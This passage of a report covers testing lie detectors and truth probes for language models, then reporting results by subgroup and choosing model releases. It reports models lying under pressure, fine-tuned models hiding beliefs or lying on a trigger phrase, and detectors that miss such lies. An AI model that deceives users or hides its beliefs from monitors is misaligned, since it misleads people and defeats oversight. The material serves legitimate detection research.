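They chose λ, a number between 0 and 1, using 500 validation examples from each dataset. On SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy was 84.1% for GPT-J's direct answers, 88.6% for the probe and 90.5% for the combination. The combination beat the probe in four of the six model-dataset pairings, mostly by a small margin.

The probes had an advantage because they learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its direct answers scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 points higher on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, but 1.7 points lower on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

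An evaluator should test the probe, the direct question and their combination separately on obscure subjects. If familiar subjects make up most of the test, the value of λ that works best overall mostly reflects them. With enough labelled claims about obscure subjects, the evaluator can choose a separate λ for them, then measure accuracy on claims not used to choose it.

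## Testing lie detectors on different kinds of lie

A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia is wrong, but it is lying only if it believes the capital is somewhere else. An evaluator can test a truth probe with a list of facts, but to test a lie detector they also need to know what the model believes. If they get that wrong, they will mislabel the answer.

### Establishing what a model believes

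MASK, the honesty benchmark from the opening section, covers facts such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For a yes-or-no fact, according to Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard page, the procedure is:

1. Ask the model about the fact three times in neutral words. If its answers differ, record that it has no belief.
2. Ask two related questions. If the answers don't fit the earlier ones, record that it has no belief.
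3. Give the model a prompt that creates a reason to lie, for example in a press statement.
4. Have a second language model convert each reply into a plain verdict on the fact, or mark it as evasive.
5. Count a lie if the verdict under pressure differs from the belief.

Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic procedure in 86.4% of cases, so about one label in seven is open to dispute. They also removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statements had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or dishonest. The benchmark counts only false statements as lies, so it excludes misleading omissions.

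A model without a stable belief also counts as not lying. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models tested, had the lowest lie rate, 13.1%, although it was outright honest in only 13.9% of cases. A single run can also underestimate how readily a model lies. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of the examples in one run. Over ten runs, it lied at least once on 63.0% of them.

The examples cover six kinds of pressure, such as defending an earlier falsehood, continuing a misleading draft or inventing statistics. Only 42 of the 500 examples in Scale AI's private set concern invented statistics. A lie rate near 50% on those would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

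### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, measures how well detectors identify lies, whereas MASK measures how often models lie. Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models with downloadable weights, divided into seven datasets. It classifies lies by what they are about and why the model tells them.

Its main probe is trained on pairs in which the same statement follows an instruction to be honest in one case and deceptive in the other. The table lists the published AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B at layer 20, along with those from *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), which trained the same kind of probe at layer 40, the middle of the model.

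| Type of lie | What it is about | Reason for lying | Lies in the dataset | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model | The model | Encouraged | 167 of 267 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Hiding insider trading | The model | Encouraged | 423 of 1,080 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Stating false facts on instruction | The world | Encouraged | 3,045 of 5,432 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
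| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | The world | Inherent | 134 of 2,134 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | The model | Inherent | 139 of 2,139 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Average | | | | 0.68 | 0.78 |

"Encouraged" means the prompt pushes the model towards lying. In the two "inherent" datasets, the model presumably lies to avoid helping with something harmful.

The layer-20 average of 0.68 is far from the result for any single type. The probe is excellent when the prompt encourages the lie and worse than guessing when it doesn't. But both inherent datasets use questions about dangerous subjects, so the difference could be due to the subject rather than the motive for lying.

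Moving to layer 40 raises the average AUROC by only 0.10, but the AUROC for denials of knowledge rises from 0.12 to 0.94 and the one for insider trading falls from 0.93 to 0.34. The average also depends heavily on how the kinds of lie are weighted. Lies told on instruction make up 78% of the lies in the table, so weighting each AUROC by the number of lies would raise the layer-20 average from 0.68 to 0.90.

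A detector can have a good AUROC for one type of lie and still flag none of those lies. Liars' Bench sets the threshold so that a detector flags 1% of the model's answers to ordinary instructions. At that threshold, the layer-40 probe flags none of the 139 lies in the last dataset in the table, nearly all of which are false denials of knowledge. The best detector overall, a language model that reads the transcripts, could not detect these lies either, because "I do not know the answer" reads the same whether or not it is true.

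The remaining two datasets come from models that the researchers fine-tuned to lie. One set of models denies knowing the user's gender, and the other gives false answers when a trigger phrase appears. On Llama's lies about gender, the layer-20 probe had an AUROC of 0.45.

### Matching the training lies to the test

If one probe can't detect every type of lie, a developer might train a separate probe for each. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried this on Gemma 2 9B, training 2,000 probes to tell whether a factual statement followed an honest or a deceptive instruction. They usually left out the end of the statement so that the probe would detect the intention to deceive instead of the falsehood. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts.

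They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including evasion, bluffing and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets, five of them from MASK. A probe with a general instruction to be honest or deceptive had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 targeted probes for each dataset gave 0.797. The largest gain was on lies about well-known facts in MASK, from 0.374 to 0.697.

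The figure of 0.797 is too optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each probe using the same data on which they scored it. They ran two fairer tests:

- They chose the best probe on half of each dataset. It was also the best on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% by chance.
- They generated new scenarios for each of the 16 types, so that they knew in advance which probe should work. The matching probe beat the general one on 12 types and was among the top three on eight.

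Targeting therefore helps, but unevenly. The scores of the 16 probes also fell into only four clusters, which suggests that probes distinguish fewer types of deception than people do. Probes trained on part of the test dataset itself did far better than the targeted probes, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, varied the lies in the training data instead of the instructions. They added fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three to the benchmark's usual training data, and tested the probes on four Liars' Bench datasets with Mistral Small 3.1 24B. These additions worked best:

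| Type of lie in the test | A fifth of the way through the model | Two thirds of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model | Exaggerations | Fabrications |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | Nothing added | Nothing added |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | Fabrications | Omissions |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | Omissions | Omissions |

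The mixture was never the best, whereas the truth probes of Liu and colleagues improved when trained on many datasets. But the mixture combined three kinds of lie from a single source, much less variety than Liu and colleagues' 41 datasets. Moustafa and colleagues also did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, so the exact order in each row is uncertain.

The failure on denials of hazardous knowledge is much clearer. In the main comparison, five probe designs had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 on this dataset. A probe trained on half of the dataset reached about 0.95 on the other half. The activations therefore contained a usable signal, but the probes trained on other lies learned nearly the opposite direction.

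### Separating knowledge from wording

A signal can separate lies from honest answers without being related to lying. In Llama's dataset of denials, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest responses do. A rule that flags every response denying knowledge of the answer would have an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

Al Zami and colleagues used this dataset to compare two directions in the model's activations. To find the persona direction, they had the model play deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as an archivist. They included ten roles of their own about denying or admitting knowledge. They then subtracted the average activations for the honest roles from the average for the deceptive ones.

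For the knowledge direction, they used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody can answer. They put the same denials after every question so that the two groups would not differ in the wording of the reply. The direction is the average of the activations after the answerable questions minus the average after the unanswerable ones.

They then restricted the test to replies that consisted only of "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The AUROCs at layer 40 were:

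| Direction | Average over five datasets | All responses in the denial dataset | Identical replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.721 |
| Knowledge | 0.825 | 0.865 | 0.793 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.778 | 0.936 | 0.779 |
| Upper end of the range for random directions | | 0.926 | 0.733 |

The last row gives the score that 97.5% of random directions stayed below. A random direction can score as high as 0.926 on the full dataset, so the persona direction's score of 0.912 is not evidence that it detects lies. Its score on identical replies is also within the random range, which suggests that it mainly tracks wording.

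The knowledge direction does better on identical replies, but its confidence interval, 0.728 to 0.852, slightly overlaps the random range. The lies and honest denials also answer different questions, so the direction may respond partly to the questions. The same test succeeded on Mistral, succeeded narrowly on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available.

Results also varied widely between models. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, the persona direction caught an average of 47% of Llama's lies, 43% of Gemma's, 14% of Mistral's and 2% of Qwen's. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the test on each type of lie for every model the detector will monitor.

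### Prompted lies and trained lies

Most tests use lies that a prompt asks for or encourages. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared these with lies that models learned through training. For the prompted lies, they used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and 64 prompts that led it to lie. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

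The trained lies come from 13 usable models, made by fine-tuning two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to hide one of seven behaviours. One, for example, treats the user as a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The table gives median balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers left unflagged.

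| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning as well as the reply scored 0.82 on the trained lies.

The probe on the reply still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so it could partly separate them from honest replies even though its threshold was nearly useless. To find out whether training caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make an ordinary Qwen model hide the user's gender. The probe on the reply and the unrelated-questions classifier were near 0.50 here too, so they fail on this type of lie even without training. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably weakened that probe.

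To make sure the trained models held the beliefs they denied, the researchers kept only responses in which the written reasoning showed the belief. They also tested whether the belief affected answers to new kinds of question. When the belief was about the user's gender, the older Qwen model acted on it in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%. An earlier model from other researchers, trained to believe that the user was female, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

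This verification is partly circular, because establishing a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. The test can include only lies that some method already exposes. Here that method was reading the reasoning, which favors the detector that also reads it. The two Qwen models are also closely related, so results on trained lies may differ for other models.

### An error in a published threshold

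Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe on the reply caught at least 96% of lies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code.

The original paper describes averaging the probe's scores over the tokens in each answer, then setting the threshold so that 1% of ordinary answers exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all those answers and set the threshold so that 1% of the tokens exceeded it. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of lies caught on the role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must therefore be higher, so the original one must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

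Differences in answer length could produce such an error. Suppose 97 of 100 ordinary answers have 100 tokens each and score below 1, while the other three have ten tokens each and score 5. The short answers contribute only 0.3% of the tokens, so the threshold set on tokens is below 1. All three short answers exceed it, which makes the false positive rate at least 3%.

This error doesn't change AUROC, so an evaluator who looks only at AUROC would miss it. A simple check is to run the finished detector on a fresh set of ordinary answers and count how many it flags. When lies are rare, the difference between flagging 1% and 3% of ordinary answers matters a great deal, because most flags may then be false.

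### When the test is at fault

A lie detector may score low on one type of lie because the labels are wrong. Cooney and colleagues examined the Liars' Bench dataset in which Llama chooses wrong answers to hazardous questions. A language model that does not refuse such questions disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

If all of these disagreements meant that the label was wrong, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77:

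0.5 + (0.66 − 0.13) / 2 = 0.765

Here 0.66 is the share of real lies among the responses labelled as lies, and 0.13 is their share among those labelled honest. The true effect is uncertain, because a model that believes a wrong answer in the key and then gives a different answer under pressure has still lied. Random label errors would pull the AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't by themselves explain the layer-20 probe's AUROC of 0.41.

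Training a probe on part of the failing dataset helps show whether the labels are a problem. In tests by Moustafa and colleagues, such probes scored 1.00 on two of the four datasets and about 0.95 on denials of hazardous knowledge, but only 0.75 to 0.82 on wrong answers to hazardous questions. Bad labels could explain the lower scores, although these were Mistral's responses and the disputed labels were on Llama's. The lies may also just be hard to detect, so someone still has to check a sample of the labels by hand.

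In other cases the model may not hold the belief that the test assumes. A model fine-tuned to deny something may have learned only to produce the denial, and a role-playing prompt may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of fine-tuned models with downloadable weights from earlier research and found limited evidence of the supposed beliefs in most of them. If a model lacks the supposed belief, a detector may be right not to flag its statement as a lie.

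Asking the model whether it lied doesn't reliably show whether it did. The ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, which many of these fine-tuned models are based on, falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Tasks where the belief affects the answer without being the subject of the question, such as the French translations, provide better evidence.

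A faulty test can also make a detector look better than it is. In the dataset where a trigger phrase makes the model lie, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of about 0.94 on the activations of the fine-tuned Llama models. Al Zami and colleagues then ran the same transcripts through the original Llama, which had not learned to lie this way. The AUROC was again about 0.94, so the text alone was enough to separate the lies from the honest answers.

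## Reporting results by group and deciding whether they are good enough

A score such as "obscure people: 70%" is hard to interpret on its own. A reader also needs to know who counted as obscure, how many questions there were, and whether the evaluator chose the group before or after seeing the errors.

### What the report should contain

A report by group should give:

1. The version and settings of the system, including the prompt, thinking and search. For a probe, this means the model, the layer, the threshold and the training data.
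2. The rule for membership of each group and the date on which the evaluator fixed it. Groups that came from a later search need a label to that effect.
3. Each group's share of the test and of real use, with the source of the second figure.
4. The number of questions in each group and how someone checked the reference answers.
5. The shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, with intervals.
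6. The worst group, and the number of groups examined, including any left out of the table.
7. The groups that nobody tested, and any questions removed from the test.

Homeyer and colleagues recommend publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a test set. Changing any question changes the hash, so others can later confirm which questions the evaluator used without having seen them in advance. An evaluator can also publish a hash of the list of groups.

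Untested groups are the easiest thing to leave out of a report. Badhe and colleagues sort rare knowledge by language, culture, specialist field and time, and these categories make a convenient checklist. An evaluator could ask whether the test included any dialects, holidays outside North America and Europe, procedural rules of lower courts, or events after the model's training ended.

Error rates are often more informative than accuracies. Barocas and colleagues cite a warning from the US standards institute NIST that readers barely notice differences between numbers close to 100%. A fall in accuracy from 98% to 96% looks trivial, but it doubles the number of errors. Barocas and colleagues also distinguish absolute from relative gaps. If two groups have error rates of 1% and 10%, the absolute gap is only 9 percentage points, but the second group encounters errors ten times as often.

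### An example for a model

Suppose a genealogy service tests a new version of its assistant on 1,000 questions with search turned off. It chose four groups of questions two weeks before the test and examined no others. A subject counts as "obscure" if its Wikipedia page is in the lowest fifth by page views or if it has no page. Each group's share of use comes from a random sample of last year's questions.

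| Group | Share of use | Questions | Correct | Wrong (95% interval) | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places and events | 50% | 400 | 94% | 4% (2.5–6.4%) | 2% |
| Famous people | 30% | 300 | 96% | 3% (1.6–5.6%) | 1% |
| Obscure people, in English | 16% | 200 | 70% | 15% (11–21%) | 15% |
| Obscure people, in Spanish | 4% | 100 | 55% | 25% (17–34%) | 20% |
| All, weighted by use | 100% | 1,000 | 89.2% | 6.3% (4.9–7.7%) | 4.5% |

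The report also states that nobody tested living people, invented people, or Spanish questions about places and famous people.

If users keep asking the same mix of questions, about 63 answers in every 1,000 will be wrong. Questions about obscure people make up 20% of the total but account for 54% of the wrong answers. The error rate is highest for questions in Spanish about obscure people, and even the lower end of that group's interval is far above the average.

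The table doesn't show that Spanish causes the extra errors. The gap between the two groups of obscure people is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and the people in the Spanish questions may be more obscure. Asking the same questions in both languages would settle this. The table also doesn't show that Spanish questions about famous people are safe, because none were asked.

### An example for a probe

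A report on a truth probe needs both a measure of how well the probe ranks true claims above false ones and the error rates at the threshold people will use. In this invented example, the probe was trained only on plain statements about famous people, and its threshold was set on similar statements. It gives a verdict on every claim, and half the claims in each group are true.

| Group | Share of use | Claims | AUROC (95% interval) | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
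|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, famous people | 85% | 400 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 5% | 93% |
| Plain, obscure people | 10% | 200 | 0.83 (0.77–0.89) | 30% | 80% |
| Negated | 3% | 200 | 0.04 (0.01–0.07) | 90% | 10% |
| With typos | 2% | 200 | 0.90 (0.86–0.94) | 2% | 40% |

The probe's accuracy is 89% when each group is weighted by how often it occurs in use. On negated claims, the probe scores false statements higher than true ones, and no threshold can correct that. On claims with typos, it ranks true statements above false ones well but rejects 60% of the true ones, so a lower threshold for this group would help.

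For claims about obscure people, the table alone can't distinguish a weakness in the probe from gaps in the model's knowledge. It also provides no evidence about lies, because the claims in the test were simply true or false and nobody had a reason to deceive.

### What medicine asks for

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published non-binding draft guidance for companies that want to sell AI medical devices. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the coming year.

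The FDA asks companies to plan their subgroup analyses before the study begins. The groups should generally include sex, age, race, ethnicity, features of the disease, hospital and equipment. Companies should give confidence intervals for all results and, where relevant, repeat the subgroup analysis for each threshold that users can select. A company needs enough patients in a subgroup to statistically support any specific claim about it, and a reasonable number in the other subgroups.

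The draft also covers devices that reject difficult cases. The FDA describes two skin-disease apps with the same diagnostic model, one of which discards more photographs as low in quality. That app will probably look more accurate, because some of the discarded photographs are good pictures of hard cases. The draft recommends reporting the share of discarded cases and recalculating the results as if the device had got all of them wrong. Doing this for the genealogy table raises the error rate for obscure people in Spanish from 25% to 45%. An abstention usually does less harm than a wrong answer, so 45% is an upper limit and not a replacement for the 25%.

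An invented example in the draft shows how much can remain unknown after a device passes overall. The device screens 25,000 patients for "Disease X", which a fifth of them have. The study must show with 95% confidence intervals that the device detects at least 75% of cases and that at least 50% of the patients it flags are ill. The device passes both tests, detecting 84% of cases and flagging patients correctly 55% of the time.

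The FDA left the subgroup intervals blank in this example, but a reader can estimate them. American Indian and Alaska Native patients make up 1.3% of the sample, or about 65 people with the disease. The device detected 81.6% of their cases, with an interval of about 71% to 89%, which is too wide to confirm that it meets the 75% target for them. At one hospital, only 51.4% of flags were correct. If a fifth of the patients there had the disease, the interval starts at about 49%, just below the target for that measure. Neither result would block the device, because the targets apply only to the whole sample.

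The FDA warns that telling users about a device's serious risks, including poor performance in a subgroup, may not be enough to control them. A device may therefore not be safe enough to sell even if its weaknesses are published.

Medical AI studies have separate reporting checklists. Researchers who follow CONSORT-AI, the 2020 checklist for clinical trials, describe any analysis of the system's errors or explain why they did none. TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 checklist for prediction model studies, includes an item on reporting performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups.

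Companies have often published too little for anyone to check subgroups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* covers 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the approvals reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied, 81.6% did not report their age, and fewer than half gave detailed performance results. OPEN MINDS reports that 12 of 24 approved devices for people with dementia had no available information about the data used to train or validate them. Many of these approvals came before the 2025 draft, so the figures don't measure compliance with it. The figures also cover only public documents, and companies may have told the regulator more.

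In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, lists ten things the agency suggests testing, including performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels, and whether the device expresses uncertainty and defers to a clinician when it should. The FDA's paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy.

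### Model cards and system cards

In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents accompanying a trained model in which developers would report results separately for relevant groups and combinations of groups. Two years later, Barocas and colleagues noted that development teams had published few well-known evaluations of this kind. They hoped model cards might change that.

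A model card can easily omit results by group. The completed card that the FDA included for the Disease X device gives overall results with their intervals, but results by race, age and hospital are only in other tables of the same document. The card's only caveat about a group is that performance may be uncertain for people under 40, because few participants were that young.

AI companies now publish similar documents for language models, often called system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, separated factuality results by benchmark and by whether the model could browse the web. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, gave a single figure for SimpleQA Verified. Neither card broke down the model's factual errors by how well known the subject was, so someone choosing a model for questions about obscure people would have had to run a separate test.

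### Four ways to decide

The genealogy service now has to choose between its old and new versions. The old one answered the same 1,000 questions, with these shares of wrong answers:

| Group | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Places and events | 8% | 4% |
| Famous people | 5% | 3% |
| Obscure people, in English | 22% | 15% |
| Obscure people, in Spanish | 19% | 25% |

**A minimum standard for every group.** Suppose the service allows at most 30% wrong answers in any group. The new version's highest error rate in any group is 25%, which is under the limit, but the interval for that group reaches 34%. The FDA generally expects companies to compare the end of the interval, rather than the score, with the target. By that test, the new version fails and the old one passes. The new version would pass if it had the same 25% error rate on about 330 questions instead of 100.

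**No group worse than before.** The new version fails here too, because errors on obscure people in Spanish rose from 19 to 25, though this could be chance. If 15 questions were answered wrongly only by the new version and nine only by the old one, the 6-point increase has a margin of error of about 9.5 points. Taken literally, the rule would block almost every update, because even if two versions were equally good in all four groups, at least one group would look worse about 94% of the time, ignoring ties. A more practical rule sets a tolerance in advance, such as 5 points, and requires enough questions to rule out a larger decline.

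**The least expected harm.** Weighted by use, the old version gives 98 wrong answers per 1,000 questions and the new one gives 63. If all errors are equally harmful, the new version is clearly better. If an error about an obscure person in Spanish does h times as much harm as any other, the totals per 1,000 questions are

Old version: 90.2 + 7.6h

New version: 53 + 10h

The old version does less harm only if h is above 15.5. Few people would set h that high, so the new version is better under this rule but not under the other two.

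The service could release the new version but have it decline all questions in Spanish about obscure people, or pass them to a human researcher. This example assumes that the system always recognises these questions, and that the researcher answers all of them and gets 5% wrong. The old version leaves 35 questions per 1,000 unanswered.

| Option | At most 30% wrong in every group | No group worse | Wrong per 1,000 | Unanswered per 1,000 |
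|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | Passes | Baseline | 98 | 35 |
| New version | Fails on the interval | Fails | 63 | 45 |
| New version, declines the weak group | Passes | Passes | 53 | 77 |
| New version, researcher takes the weak group | Passes | Passes | 55 | 37 |

Declining gives the fewest wrong answers and passes both group rules, but it loses the 55% of answers in that group that were correct. Let c be the harm of leaving a question unanswered, as a fraction of the harm of a wrong answer. Within the group, answering causes an average harm of 0.25 + 0.20c per question, and declining causes a harm of c. Declining is therefore better only if c is below about 0.31.

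The researcher is the best option if the service can afford it. At 10,000 questions a day, people would have to answer 400 of them. Search would be cheaper, but obscure people may have few reliable pages online, so the service would have to retest the group with search turned on before relying on it.

A sensible order is to set an error limit for each group where errors are serious, then choose the option with the least expected harm among those that pass, counting unanswered questions as a harm. A lower score than the previous version's is best treated as a reason to collect more questions. In this example, the service would hire the researcher. If it couldn't, declining to answer would still do less harm than keeping the old version, unless an unanswered question were worse than a wrong answer.

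### Objections

A table with many rows makes it easier to quote results selectively. A developer can advertise the best group, and a critic can quote the worst one without mentioning that it contains 20 questions. Fixing the groups in advance and reporting the number of questions in each can limit this but can't prevent it. The FDA's stricter standard for specific claims is a good model because a similar rule would require anyone advertising a result for one group to test that group properly.

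Developers can also train a model to do well on the groups they know an evaluator will check. This is not always bad. Barocas and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that *Gender Shades* led the three companies to address the differences it found. If a model gets better at answering new questions about obscure people, its users benefit, whatever the developer's motive.

Scores become misleading when developers train on the test questions, or improve results on the listed groups and neglect the rest. Homeyer and colleagues recommend using a test set only once on a finished system, keeping it unpublished, and leaving the evaluation to an independent body. An evaluator can publish the rules for grouping questions while keeping the questions secret, and can add a few groups that developers don't know about. Outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, so a second independent body should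 audit them.

A minimum standard does not measure performance above the minimum. A version that gave 29% wrong answers in every group would meet the genealogy service's limit, given enough questions, even though its wrong answers would rise from 63 to 290 per 1,000. The service therefore also needs a limit on the average rate of wrong answers, which is the main reason to keep publishing a headline score next to the results by group.

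The last objection is that anyone who divides a test finely enough will find a failing group, if only by chance. Suppose a model's true error rate is 15% everywhere and an evaluator divides the test into 50 groups of 20 questions. The chance that the model gets more than 30% of the questions wrong in at least one group is about two in three.

A release rule should therefore apply only to groups that were listed before the test and have enough questions. A group found by splitting the results afterward should be added to the list for the next test if the failure recurs on new questions. But when the possible harm is severe, such as giving a wrong voting deadline days before an election, waiting for statistical certainty may be more dangerous than acting early. Sending those questions to a reliable source in the meantime does little harm if the failure turns out not to be real.
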